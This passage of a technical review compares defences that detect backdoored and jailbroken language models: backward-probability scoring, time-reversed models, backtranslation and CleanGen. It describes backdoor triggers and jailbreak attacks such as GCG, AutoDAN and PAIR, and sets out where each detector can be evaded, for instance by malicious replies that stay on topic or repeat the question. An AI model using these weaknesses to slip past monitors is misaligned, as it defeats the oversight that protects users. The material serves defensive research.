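| WMT | Synonym | 0.04 / 0.93 | 99.7 | 3.6 |
| Dialogue | Insertion | 0.02 / 0.97 | 4.13 | 0.40 |
| Dialogue | Synonym | 0.05 / 0.93 | 3.85 | 0.44 |

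The preprint has results for all four attacks on dialogue. False-alarm rates range from 0.02 to 0.17, and the detection rate against the triggerless attack is 0.86. For the syntactic attack, Sun and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.03. This is probably a misprint for 0.93, since the BLEU scores in the same table are those of a defence that worked. The published version can't be used to check this, because its column for the syntactic attack on dialogue contains the results for the insertion attack.

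These are the best results of any defence in the comparison, and the lead is largest where the others were weak. Against synonym triggers in dialogue, the backward score caught 93% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean prompts, while the paraphrase variant of the first defence caught 80% and flagged 25%. The backward score also did little damage to clean translations, whose BLEU score fell only from 28.4 to 28.0 under the syntactic attack on IWSLT.

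Even so, at the earlier rate of one trigger in 10,000 prompts, a false-alarm rate of 0.02 would mean about 200 false alarms per attack. It is also a little unclear what the detection rate measures. Sun and colleagues define it as the share of inputs in which the defence identifies the trigger word. But a triggerless attack has no such word, and the backward score rates whole prompts, so they presumably counted every attacked prompt that the score flagged.

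### Why the malicious replies predicted their prompts badly

Sun and colleagues attribute the results to relevance. They argue that a malicious reply should predict the prompt badly because it differs from the replies that the prompt allows. But each malicious dialogue reply and its clean counterpart were both recorded replies to the same line, so it isn't obvious why the malicious one should predict that line any worse.

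They did not test their explanation. The following comparison with two alternatives is based on their figures, and nobody has yet run the experiments needed to decide among the three explanations.

Alternatively, the trigger may make the prompt improbable, and the reply may hardly matter. The insertion results fit this well. ONION doesn't use the reply, yet it caught 94% of insertion attacks on dialogue with a false-alarm rate of 0.03, almost the same as the backward score. Results in an earlier version of the preprint also fit. Sun and colleagues deleted words from dialogue prompts and measured the change in perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia text. This caught 79% of inserted triggers and wrongly flagged 4% of clean cases. Measuring the change in the reply with BERTScore caught 67% and wrongly flagged 25%.

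The other attacks are harder to explain this way. ONION was little better than guessing against triggerless attacks on dialogue, where it caught 51% and flagged 47% of clean prompts. The backward score caught 86% and flagged at most 17%. However, ONION is an imperfect substitute for the prompt's contribution to the backward score. Deleting one word can't undo a sentence structure the way a paraphrase can, and a model trained on subtitles may assign some structures a much lower probability than GPT-2 does. This argument is weakest for triggerless attacks, because their poisoned sentences are supposed to be normal, so the replies probably contributed something to the score there.

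They may have contributed through their vocabulary. Since only the malicious dialogue replies contain terms from the hate-speech dictionary, a backward model trained on the clean pairs has never read those terms in a reply. Neural networks often behave erratically on words they haven't learned, so the model might give the prompt a low probability simply because it couldn't interpret the reply. (It may have had some exposure to the terms, because they can occur in prompts. One of the clean prompts that Sun and colleagues print as examples contains one.)

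This would explain why the score worked against such different triggers, since they all lead to replies with the same kind of vocabulary. The same explanation might apply to translation. The models translated from English into German, but the malicious output, "you are attacked.", was in English. The backward model was trained on German input, so that sentence would have been unfamiliar to it whether or not it matched the source. If unfamiliarity is the main reason for the results, the score, like a word filter, could fail against malicious replies in ordinary words.

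Relevance must have played some part in translation, because a good translation almost determines its source, while a sentence that is the same every time gives no information about it. Suppose a 17-token source has a surprisal of 6 bits per token for a model that reads the fixed sentence and 1 bit per token for one that reads the correct translation. The difference is 5 bits per token, or 85 bits in total.

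Replies in conversation are far less informative about their prompts. Even "John", an unusually revealing reply, reduced the prompt's surprisal by only 7.6 bits in the invented example, or 1.5 bits per token. Yet against synonym triggers the score caught 93% of attacks in both dialogue and translation, with false-alarm rates of 0.05 in dialogue and 0.04 in WMT. If relevance alone produced these results, dialogue should have been much harder than translation, so the trigger or the unfamiliar words probably contributed too.

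The recorded conversations also give little reason to expect malicious replies to be less relevant. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a character says "i said i'm sorry" and the malicious reply is a natural one, a coarsely worded question about why the speaker is being so difficult. In another, the clean reply to "hey what did i do?" is "where are the psycho rangers?", which doesn't seem to follow. One reason for such mismatches is that the subtitles don't identify the speakers. Li and colleagues warned that two consecutive lines may come from different scenes or from the same character. This weakens the connection between prompt and reply in both clean and malicious pairs.

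Rudeness doesn't make a reply irrelevant either. When Li and colleagues used mutual information to choose replies to "What are you doing?", the six best candidates included "I told you to shut up" and "Get out of here."

One figure supports the relevance account. The 134,436 different malicious replies are spread over 41 million malicious training pairs, so each occurs about 305 times on average. An insult that follows hundreds of different lines is nearly as uninformative about its prompt as "I don't know". But Sun and colleagues don't report how many different prompts those pairs contain, or how often the clean replies repeat. The detector also scores replies that the suspect model generates, which may be more generic than the recorded ones. This applies to the model's normal replies too, so it's hard to predict which group would be more generic.

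Overall, the trigger alone could account for most of the insertion result. For the synonym and triggerless attacks on dialogue, unfamiliar vocabulary explains the figures at least as well as relevance does. A few inexpensive tests could distinguish the explanations:

- Score each prompt with log p(x) − log p(x̃) alone, using the same alterations. If this catches nearly as many attacks, the replies hardly matter.
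- Retrain the backward model on clean prompts that include insulting replies. If detection collapses, unfamiliar words were responsible.
- Compare how well each malicious reply predicts its own prompt with how well it predicts a random one. If the two are about equal, the malicious replies really are uninformative.

### Data and computing requirements

The backward model is an auxiliary model, although Sun and colleagues write that their defences don't rely on any. Training it requires a large set of conversations that the defender trusts. A model trained on poisoned pairs would learn that insults follow prompts containing "cf". It would then give those prompts a high probability after an insult, which would hide the attack.

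A defender with enough clean conversations to train a backward model could often use them to train a clean dialogue model instead and discard the suspect one. For the small models that Sun and colleagues tested, this seems the more obvious solution. A backward model is easier to justify when the suspect model is a large chatbot that the defender couldn't reproduce. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018), a review of work on bland replies, lists the time needed to train a backward model as a drawback. A ready-made language model that predicts text from end to beginning could save some of that time.

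Checking a prompt also takes time. The suspect model has to generate as many replies as in the first defence, and the backward model has to score each one. Scoring is faster than generating because the backward model can process all the tokens of a known prompt at once. But, as Li and colleagues found when choosing replies, p(x|y) isn't available until the reply is complete. A monitor that uses it can't stop an insult halfway through, and a chatbot that displays its words as it writes them will have shown the user the whole reply before the check finishes.

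### Malicious replies that stay on topic

Even if relevance explains the published results, the score can miss harmful replies that are relevant. Suppose a backdoored model says that the capital of France is Lyon. "Lyon" fits a question about French cities, so it may predict the prompt nearly as well as "Paris" does. If the backward probabilities were 0.01 for "Lyon" and 0.02 for "Paris", they would differ by 1 bit, or about 0.14 bits per token for a seven-token prompt. The harmless change from "John" to "I don't know" makes a far larger difference.

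The same is true of malicious text that accompanies a normal reply. If a model answers "John" and adds a link to a fraudulent shop, the name still makes the question easier to predict. The link might lower the backward probability from 0.2 to 0.15, a difference of only 0.08 bits per token. Chen and colleagues tested the paraphrase defence against attacks of this kind on Llama 2, but they did not test the backward score. An attacker who knew about the detector could also have the malicious reply repeat the user's question, which would make the prompt very easy to predict.

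Clean replies can vary in detail. "Yes" and "Yes, with milk but no sugar" are both valid answers to "Do you want tea?", but the longer one makes the question much easier to guess. If their backward probabilities were 0.0005 and 0.05, a change from one to the other would score 1.3 bits per token on a five-token prompt. Backward probability therefore avoids the false alarm that the number of valid replies caused with forward probability, but it can raise one when valid replies differ in how informative they are.

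### Later use and replication

A limited search of research papers up to October 2026 found no independent replication of the backward score and no detailed criticism of it. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) describes the score as a general defence that can handle one-to-many tasks such as dialogue, but provides no new measurements to support this. It also says that defenders have paid little attention to filtering poisoned inputs for text-generation models.

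*ConfGuard* lists Sun and colleagues' work among the defences that examine outputs. It objects that these defences usually need several runs of the model, which makes them too slow for real-time use with large language models. Its experiments borrow the idea of comparing the meaning of two outputs to evaluate a rival defence, but they leave out the backward score. The published evidence for the score therefore comes from Sun and colleagues' experiments, which used small models and dialogue attacks that always used words from a hate-speech dictionary.

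## Recovering the prompt with large language models

Sun and colleagues had to train a backward model on clean conversations before they could score replies. Large language models offer two other ways to recover a prompt from its reply.

There are two ways to work backwards from a response to its prompt with a large language model. The first is to ask an ordinary model. Given the text "John is the answer to question:", the model can write a question, or a program can compute the probability that the model gives to the real one, "What is your name?". The second is to train a model on text with its tokens in reverse order, so that it predicts earlier tokens from later ones. After "John", such a model might continue with "? name your is What".

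Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, built both kinds and called them time-reversed language models (TRLMs):

- TRLM-Fo is an ordinary model with a prompt like the one above.
- TRLM-Ba learned only from reversed text.
- TRLM-FoBa read every second training sequence in reverse, so it can work in either order.

### Reranking by forward and backward probability

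They used these models mainly for reranking, in which a chatbot writes several replies to one prompt and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. They analysed reranking by treating it as an approximation to retraining the chatbot so that its replies score as highly as possible without its probabilities moving too far from the original ones.

If the score is the logarithm of the forward probability, the retrained model's probabilities are proportional to

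p(y|x)^(1 + α)

where α is larger when the retraining can move further from the original. Raising probabilities to a power makes the likely replies likelier and leaves their order unchanged, just as lowering the temperature does. If the score is the logarithm of the backward probability, the new probabilities are proportional to

p(y|x) × p(x|y)^α

and the order can change. The table below applies both formulas, with α = 1, to three of the invented replies to "What is your name?" from the previous section. It shows how they divide the probability among themselves.

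| Reply | Original share | After forward scoring | After backward scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | 59% | 78% | 83% |
| "I don't know" | 29% | 19% | 0.2% |
| "David" | 12% | 3% | 17% |

Forward scoring penalises "David" for being a less common name. Backward scoring keeps the ratio between the two names at five to one and almost eliminates the bland reply.

Yerram and colleagues also prove that backward scoring can remove wrong answers in a simplified setting where the forward model mixes up questions that differ by one token. For example, the forward model might answer "Helsinki" to a question about the capital of France because it mixed up France and Finland. A backward model given "Helsinki" would not produce a question about France, so the wrong answer gets a score of zero. The proof requires that similar questions never have the same or nearly the same answers, and "I don't know"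 breaks that condition.

### Results on AlpacaEval and document search

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 requests. For each one, a version of GPT-4 judges whether a model's reply is better than GPT-4's own. The win rates below correct for the judge's preference for long replies. Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google chatbot, wrote 16 replies to each request, and each scorer picked one.

| Scorer | What it predicts | Win rate |
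|---|---|---|
| TRLM-Ba | Prompt from reply | 32.44% |
| TRLM-FoBa, reversed order | Prompt from reply | 31.18% |
| TRLM-FoBa, normal order | Prompt from reply | 30.55% |
| TRLM-Fo | Prompt from reply | 29.19% |
| Gemini itself | Reply from prompt | 27.05% |
| No reranking, one reply | – | 24.38% |
| Separate forward model | Reply from prompt | 24.27% |

Reranking replies with TRLM-Ba did 5.4 percentage points better than having Gemini score its own replies. The separate forward model had the same design and training text as the TRLMs, but the replies it chose were no better than a single reply without reranking. TRLM-Fo also reads text in the normal order, but it predicts the prompt instead of the reply. It did 4.9 points better than the forward model, so much of the gain came from predicting the prompt. Training on reversed text, as in TRLM-Ba, added about 3 points more.

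TRLM-Ba's advantage over self-scoring was much smaller when Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, wrote the replies, at 31.84% to 30.74%. That 1.1-point difference is slightly smaller than the standard error of about 1.2 points that Yerram and colleagues report for the uncorrected win rates.

The direction of prediction mattered far more in document search. NFCorpus pairs health questions in plain English with technical medical documents. Its usual score, which is higher when relevant documents are ranked near the top, was 3.89 out of 100 when the model predicted the document from the question and 48.08 when TRLM-Fo predicted the question from the document. Yerram and colleagues attribute this gap to the difference in complexity between the two texts. The probability of a long technical document depends largely on how predictable it is regardless of the question.

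These tests, like Li and colleagues' experiments, compare how well candidates match the same prompt, so the results don't directly apply to a detector, which has to compare different prompts.

### Guessing the question behind a disguised request

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a safety-trained model will answer it. A filter that checks only the prompt may miss the request, but the answer often makes it obvious.

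Yerram and colleagues therefore had a TRLM generate several questions that could have led to the answer, then ran the same filter on those questions. If the filter rejected more than a set number, the system withheld the answer. They used GPT-3.5 as the filter, and every harmful question they tested was one it had let through. They also tested the method on two sets of safe questions, including a hard set that GPT-4 wrote to sound harmful.

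| Model and number of rejections allowed | Missed, hand-labelled questions | Missed, jailbreaks | False alarms, hard safe questions | False alarms, easy safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRLM-Ba, 2 | 18% | 53% | 0% | 8% |
| TRLM-Ba, 4 | 27% | 65% | 0% | 2% |
| TRLM-Ba, 6 | 27% | 69% | 0% | 2% |
| TRLM-Fo, 2 | 0% | 36% | 17% | 2% |
| TRLM-Fo, 4 | 36% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| TRLM-Fo, 6 | 45% | 71% | 6% | 0% |

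(These are the versions without instruction tuning.)

Yerram and colleagues prefer TRLM-Ba because it raised few false alarms, but TRLM-Fo missed fewer harmful questions in both sets when two rejections were allowed. Even the best setting missed more than a third of the jailbreaks. Both sets were small. The hand-labelled set had 11 questions, so a miss rate of 18% means two missed questions, and the jailbreak set had about 70.

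### The backtranslation defence

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, replace the filter with the chatbot's own refusals. Their defence works as follows:

1. The chatbot answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal and the procedure ends.
2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses the request behind it. Its instructions tell it to give the most harmful request if several are possible.
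3. The chatbot answers the guessed request.
4. If it refuses this time, the user gets the standard refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original answer, unchanged.

In one example, the attacker's prompt told GPT-3.5 to play a criminal mastermind planning "the heist of the century", and GPT-3.5 produced a plan. From the plan, the second model guessed the request "Steal from a high-value target." GPT-3.5 refused the guessed request, so the defence withheld the plan. The method works because the attacker controls the wording of the prompt but has less control over the wording of the answer. It assumes that the chatbot refuses harmful requests when they are stated plainly.

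Wang and colleagues tested the defence on 50 harmful requests. The next table gives the share of attacks that failed against Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot with weak safety training.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing the prompt | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, which adds an optimised string of gibberish | 8% | 84% | 98% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves long, readable prompts | 4% | 30% | 96% |
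| PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt | 8% | 80% | 94% |
| PAIR, with access to the defended system | 8% | 4% | 56% |

These figures use a lenient standard for success. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each final answer from 1 to 10, and the defence counted as successful unless the rating was 10. Adding one example of how to behave to the chatbot's prompt worked better than backtranslation against three of five attacks on GPT-3.5, but much worse on Vicuna.

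On 80 harmless prompts, the defence lowered the average quality rating only slightly, from 8.71 to 8.60 out of 10 for GPT-3.5 and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna. Vicuna's average response time rose from 42 to 87 seconds, or to 50 if the program checked only the first 20 tokens of the second answer for a refusal.

### A forward threshold inside the defence

The second model sometimes guesses wrongly, and guessing a harmful request for a harmless answer leads to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues therefore added a check between the second and third steps. The program computes the average log-probability that the chatbot gives to the first 150 tokens of its answer y after the guessed request x′. If the average is −2.0 or lower, the program treats the guess as wrong and releases the answer without prompting the chatbot with x′.

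With natural logarithms, the threshold of −2.0 corresponds to a surprisal of 2.9 bits per token. Because the check applies this fixed threshold to forward probability, it can't distinguish a wrong guess from a correct guess about an open request. One of the harmful requests in the experiments asked for a social media post that encourages drunk driving, and thousands of different posts would satisfy it. If the chatbot's post averaged 3.2 bits per token, the program would release it even if the second model had guessed the request exactly. The one-to-many property would therefore let harmful answers through here, instead of causing false alarms as it did elsewhere.

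Wang and colleagues tried several thresholds with Vicuna and PAIR:

| Threshold | Attacks that failed | Quality on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 94% | 6.11 |
| −2.0 | 94% | 6.34 |
| −1.0 | 90% | 6.40 |

With a threshold of −2.0, the check improved response quality without letting any more attacks through, perhaps because tuned chatbots write predictable text. With a threshold of −1.0, it let through two more of the 50 attacks. This confirms that the check can release harmful answers, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether those two requests were open-ended.

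A fairer check would compare the answer's surprisal with that of other answers to x′. But the chatbot refuses to answer when x′ is harmful, so the program would need a model without safety training to write the other answers.

### LEDOM, a model trained on reversed text

The TRLM models were not released, but Yin, Cheng and colleagues trained an open reverse model in *LEDOM* (2025). It has versions with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, both trained on 435 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code in reverse order. For comparison, the researchers also trained forward models with the same design on the same data.

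LEDOM can generate a plausible beginning for a given ending. Given a worked answer about somebody who eats three eggs a day for a week, it wrote a matching question about a cat that loves eggs. But it learned more slowly than the forward models and ended with a higher average surprisal. The 7-billion-parameter version correctly answered 39% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 57% for its forward counterpart.

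Yin and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that the text before a token is more informative than the text after it. That can't be true on average for a perfect model, because the chain rule gives the whole text the same entropy in both directions, as they acknowledge. The difference must therefore come from what a model of limited size can easily learn. It may also depend on the training setup, since *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites recent studies in which the learning curves for reversed text matched those for forward text.

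To rerank replies, Yin and colleagues use the score

p(y|x)^(1 − λ) × p(x|y)^λ

where a forward model supplies the first factor and LEDOM the second. Its logarithm is the weighted sum that Li and colleagues had used against bland replies ten years earlier. Yin and colleagues also give a reason why the backward direction should suit long replies:

H(Y|X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

Suppose prompts have an entropy of 40 bits, replies have an entropy of 200 bits, and knowing either one reduces uncertainty about the other by 30 bits. Then 170 bits of uncertainty remain about the reply given the prompt, but only 10 bits remain about the prompt given the reply. Predicting the prompt loses this advantage in film subtitles, where prompts and replies are about equally long. Even when uncertainty about the prompt is low, its likelihood given the reply may not separate good replies from bad ones.

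They trained LEDOM further on 100,000 worked solutions, then tested the score on mathematics. Three forward models each wrote 64 solutions per problem. The table shows some of the results as percentages of problems solved.

| Forward model and test | Single most probable solution | Random choice from 64 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenMath, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 23.3 |
| QwenMath, MATH-500 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 80.8 |
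| QwenMath, GSM8K | 95.6 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeekMath, AMC 2023 | 12.5 | 18.6 | 27.5 |
| OpenMath2, AMC 2023 | 40.0 | 24.8 | 40.0 |

The largest gains come from small tests. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, QwenMath went from five correct solutions to seven. Yin and colleagues conclude that backward scores identify correct reasoning that forward probability can't distinguish, but they didn't try reranking the 64 solutions by forward probability alone. The AlpacaEval comparison did include forward reranking, so it is better evidence that the direction of scoring matters.

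### Two successors from 2026

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes FLIP, in which an ordinary language model reads a reply and writes the instruction that most plausibly produced it. This needs neither reversed training nor token probabilities. The score is the F1 overlap between the guessed and real instructions, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. If the real instruction is "what did you do at the weekend" and the guess is "what did you do on saturday", they share four words and have 13 in total, so the score is 8/13, or about 0.62.

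FLIP was tested with 13 small models on a benchmark where the task is to pick the best of four replies, so guessing gives 25%. When the main difference was whether replies stayed on topic, FLIP was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best method that asked the same models to judge the replies directly. FLIP scored only 27.9% on factual accuracy, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on following precise instructions.

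FLIP did best on long replies, which contain more clues about the prompt. The researchers left out a part of the benchmark with one-word answers, where a plausible guess at the prompt can score poorly. If the reply to "What is your name?" is "John", a model might guess "name a common English first name", which shares one word with the real prompt and scores only 0.2. The researchers also left out the safety prompts, because a good reply to those is a refusal.

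In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) search for a readable prompt that could have produced a given answer. They point out that searching only for the prompt that makes the answer most probable tends to find gibberish, so their method also rewards prompts that are probable as text. It starts with a guess from a small model fine-tuned on reversed questions and answers, then repeatedly changes, adds or deletes words. They didn't use it to rerank replies or detect attacks. The preference for readable prompts could be a disadvantage for detecting backdoors, since a trigger such as "cf" is an unreadable string that makes a particular reply probable.

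### Backdoored replies to harmless prompts

Most of these systems either choose among ordinary replies or expose harmful requests. A backdoor detector must instead recognise a bad reply to a prompt that may be harmless apart from its trigger. Other experiments may have tested these systems on a backdoored model, but none of these did, so their success rates don't measure how well the systems would detect backdoors.

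Backtranslation is promising here because it can produce a prompt without the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a chatbot answer "What is your name?" with an insult. The second model is given only the insult and might reconstruct the prompt as "Insult me." Without the trigger, the chatbot would behave normally and might refuse. When Chen and colleagues tested paraphrasing the prompt instead, the trigger often remained.

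The check on forward probability could undo this benefit, because without the trigger, the backdoored chatbot may give its own insult a low probability even when the guessed prompt is sensible. The program would then release the insult unchecked.

Some malicious replies would still pass. If the chatbot names Lyon as the capital of France or recommends a fraudulent shop, the guessed request is probably harmless, so the chatbot will answer it. Comparing the guess with the real prompt, as FLIP does, might catch a shop advertisement that has nothing to do with the question. But it would also give low scores to "John" and "I don't know", so it could raise many false alarms in conversations with short replies.

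## Comparing the suspect model with a reference model

Almost any account of a weekend is improbable under any good model because so many accounts are valid. Two models scoring the same account both give it a low probability for this reason. Dividing one probability by the other removes this shared effect and leaves a ratio that depends on how the two models differ.

### How the entropy cancels

Let q be the distribution that the replies to a prompt come from, and let p and r be the probabilities that two models give to those replies. Under each model, the expected surprisal is the entropy of q plus the divergence of q from that model. Subtracting one expected surprisal from the other gives

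average of log₂ [p(y) / r(y)] = D(q‖r) − D(q‖p)

The entropy appears in both surprisals, so it cancels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use this to explain why image detectors based on ratios worked well while those based on a single model's probabilities failed.

In such a detector, p is a model of normal data and r is a background model, which covers a broader range of data. The detector flags an item if the model of normal data gives it too little probability compared with the background model.

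This would solve the problem with the two invented prompts about the capital of France and the weekend. Suppose a background model splits its probability equally between valid and anomalous replies to each prompt, while a trusted model keeps the probabilities from the earlier example.

| Reply | Trusted model | Background model | log₂ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
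| A wrong capital | 0.01 | 0.05 | −2.3 |
| A valid account of a weekend | 0.00095 | 0.0005 | 0.9 |
| An odd account of a weekend | 0.000005 | 0.00005 | −3.3 |

Flagging every reply with a negative score makes no errors, whereas no single threshold on surprisal worked for both prompts.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's explanation assumes that the trusted model fits normal data well and that the background model fits anomalous data about as well as normal data, or better. A background model trained only on polite text might give an insult even less probability than the trusted model does, which would make the insult look normal.

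Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem trace the method to a 1994 paper on novelty detection and describe several more recent background models for images. One was trained on randomly altered copies of the normal images and another on millions of unrelated images. A third was a compression program such as PNG, which makes smaller files from simpler images, so file size can stand in for surprisal. In dialogue, PMI is the same kind of ratio, and its background model ignores the prompt.

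The cancellation holds on average, but the ratio for a single reply can be far from that average. Two clean models may assign different probabilities to the name "Ebenezer". Small differences also add up over a long reply. If the log ratio of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the total for a 200-token reply has a standard deviation of about 14 bits. Scores can therefore still be much noisier for open prompts that draw long replies than for narrow prompts.

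### Why backdoor detection reverses the sign

To look for a backdoor, the defender divides the suspect model's probability of a reply by the reference model's. A high ratio is the warning sign, because the attacker's training has raised the probability of the malicious reply only in the suspect model. In novelty detection the warning sign is a low ratio, so a defender who used the suspect model as the trusted model would rate the malicious reply as the most normal of all.

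When the replies are samples from the suspect model, q equals p and the second divergence is zero. The average log ratio is then D(p‖r), which measures how much the suspect model differs from the reference model on that prompt. The number of valid replies has no direct effect on it.

Three invented replies show how this works. The log ratios use natural logarithms, with bits in brackets.

| Reply | Suspect model | Reference model | Ratio | Log ratio |
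|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid account of a weekend | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 1.25 | 0.2 (0.3) |
| A planted reply | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 900,000 | 13.7 (19.8) |
| A correct specialist answer | 0.6 | 0.001 | 600 | 6.4 (9.2) |

The account of the weekend is improbable under both models, so its score is close to zero. The planted reply scores much higher, and would even if the attacker had trained the model on a thousand different insults. Each insult might then have a probability of 0.0009 under the suspect model, about the same as the valid account. But if the reference model gave each one a probability of one in a billion, the ratio would still be 900,000.

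A specialist answer is likely to cause a false alarm. If the suspect model has had extra training on medical texts and the reference model hasn't, the suspect model will give a correct medical answer far more probability than the reference model does, just as it would with a planted reply. The ratio measures how much the two models disagree, whatever the reason.

Some malicious replies would score lower than this correct answer. If a backdoor makes the suspect model name Lyon as the capital of France with probability 0.9, and the reference model gives Lyon 0.01, the log ratio is only 4.5. No probability can exceed 1, so the ratio is at most 1/r(y). A malicious reply that is plausible under the reference model therefore can't get a high score, however strongly the attacker trained the suspect model to produce it.

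The planted shop advertisement from the earlier example is a borderline case. It was one of a thousand valid accounts of a weekend, so a clean model's surprisal could not reveal it. If the suspect model gives it a probability of 0.9 and the reference model 0.00095, the log ratio is 6.9. The specialist answer has a log ratio of 6.4, so a threshold would have to fall between these two close values to flag the advertisement but not the specialist answer.

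### CleanGen

CleanGen applies the ratio to each token while the model is writing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, designed it for people who download a fine-tuned model without knowing what data went into it. It works as follows:

1. The suspect model writes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model computes its own probability for each of them, in a single pass.
3. The program divides the suspect model's probability for each token by the reference model's.
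4. If a token's ratio is 20 or more, the program discards it and everything after it. The reference model writes a replacement, and the suspect model continues from there.

A threshold of 20 means that CleanGen never replaces a token to which the reference model gives a probability above 5%.

Li, Xu and colleagues made their reference models by fine-tuning Llama models on 2,000 public examples, mostly ordinary chats. They tested CleanGen on five backdoored 7-billion-parameter models built by other researchers. In the next table, quality is the score out of 10 that a language model gave to responses on the first turn of MT-bench, a set of varied requests.

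| Attack | Success without defence | Success with CleanGen | Quality without defence | Quality with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the sentiment of replies | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 |
| Inserting a line into program code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 |
| Favouring a brand | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 |
| Harmful replies, single turn | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 |
| Harmful replies, several turns | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 |

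The results hardly changed with thresholds of 5, 10 or 50. Generation took 1.3 times as long on average. Checking one token at a time took 1.85 times as long as having no defence, and checking twenty at a time took 1.93 times as long, because the program had to discard more text whenever it found a suspicious token.

CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in replies to clean prompts. Even if each token had only a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, independent of the others, a detector that flagged any reply containing such a token would flag 64% of clean 50-token replies.

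CleanGen can tolerate these errors because it repairs the reply instead of blocking it. If it wrongly rejects "David" and the reference model writes "John", the user still gets a valid reply. A false alarm does little harm on an open prompt because many replies are valid, which probably helps explain why the quality scores barely moved.

Counting the replaced tokens wouldn't reliably detect attacks either. In the code attack, the malicious line was a small part of the program, and CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens in triggered replies than in clean ones.

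### A test on questions with short answers

A wrong replacement does more damage when only one answer is correct. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested CleanGen on four sets of short-answer questions. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on data in which a tenth of the examples had a trigger. The malicious reply was the normal answer followed by an invitation to click a harmful link.

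CleanGen stopped almost every attack. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, the attack success rate fell from 95–99% to zero. The next table gives the percentage of clean questions each system answered correctly. The ranges cover three kinds of trigger.

| Questions | Reference model alone | Suspect model alone | Suspect model with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 29.3 | 46.4–47.6 | 31.1–32.8 |
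| FreebaseQA | 54.8 | 62.4–63.5 | 29.1–33.7 |
| NQ, with a passage to read | 59.6 | 72.1–74.3 | 32.1–33.2 |
| CoQA, with a passage to read | 64.7 | 70.7–72.3 | 53.4–54.4 |

The accuracy figures use exact matching, so an answer counts as correct only if it is identical to the expected one. If the expected answer were "Jamie Bell", "The actor was Jamie Bell" would be marked wrong. Wu and colleagues describe the measure as a lower bound on accuracy.

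Strict matching can't fully explain the loss, because the reference model on its own scored 54.8% on FreebaseQA by the same measure. On three of the four datasets, the combination did worse than either model alone.

But strict matching could make each replacement much more damaging. FreebaseQA answers average 4.8 tokens, and one changed token is enough to spoil a match. If CleanGen replaced 5% of tokens independently and every replacement spoiled a correct answer, accuracy would fall from 63% to about 49%. A replacement rate of 12% to 15% would account for the whole loss. Such a rate is plausible because Wu and colleagues used Llama 2 without fine-tuning as the reference model. They reasoned that someone who had a well-trained reference model would have no reason to train the suspect model.

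The two models may also differ on where an answer should end. After "Jamie Bell", the fine-tuned model might give the token that ends the reply a probability of 0.99, while the reference model gives it 0.03. The ratio would be 33, so CleanGen would remove the ending and the reference model would add more words. The longer answer would fail an exact-match test, even though a person would still accept it.

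Differences between the training and test instructions could have caused more disagreements. On WebQA and FreebaseQA, the training instructions asked for a list of all relevant answers, while the test instructions asked for one short answer. But NQ used the same instructions for training and testing, and CleanGen's losses there were even larger.

A looser measure that accepted any reply containing the correct answer would show how many of the lost answers were really wrong, but Wu and colleagues don't report one. Some of the 30-point loss on FreebaseQA probably comes from acceptable answers in the wrong form, but how much is unknown.

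Wu and colleagues also found CleanGen much slower than its developers did. Generating answers for the CoQA test took 143 minutes with CleanGen and 9 minutes without a defence. *ConfGuard*, whose detector is described below, measured a 2.4-fold increase on a different set of questions. Frequent replacements may explain part of the difference, since the suspect model must start again from the point of each replacement.

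### Choosing a reference model

The comparison depends on the reference model being competent at the suspect model's task and not sharing its backdoor.

A detector may raise more false alarms when the two models differ too much. *ConfGuard* turned CleanGen into a detector by comparing the meaning of the suspect model's normal reply with that of the reply after CleanGen's replacements. This detector wrongly flagged only 2% of clean inputs on general chats, but 54% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. *ConfGuard* suggests that the models gave very different probabilities to clean answers on CommonsenseQA because they differed in size and fine-tuning.

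A more competent reference model would cause fewer false alarms, but it would also leave less reason to use the suspect model. The method is most useful when the reference model is good enough to recognise normal replies but noticeably worse than the suspect model at writing them. A small general chatbot may meet this condition for everyday conversation, but it is less likely to when the suspect model is trained in a specialist field, where the reference model assigns low probability to correct answers.

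If both models share the backdoor, they both give the malicious reply a high probability and the ratio is close to 1. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that CleanGen relies on the models not sharing a backdoor. When they tested reference models with a different backdoor, at most 5% of attacks succeeded. Each backdoor needs its own trigger, so the reference model behaved normally when the prompt contained only the suspect model's trigger.

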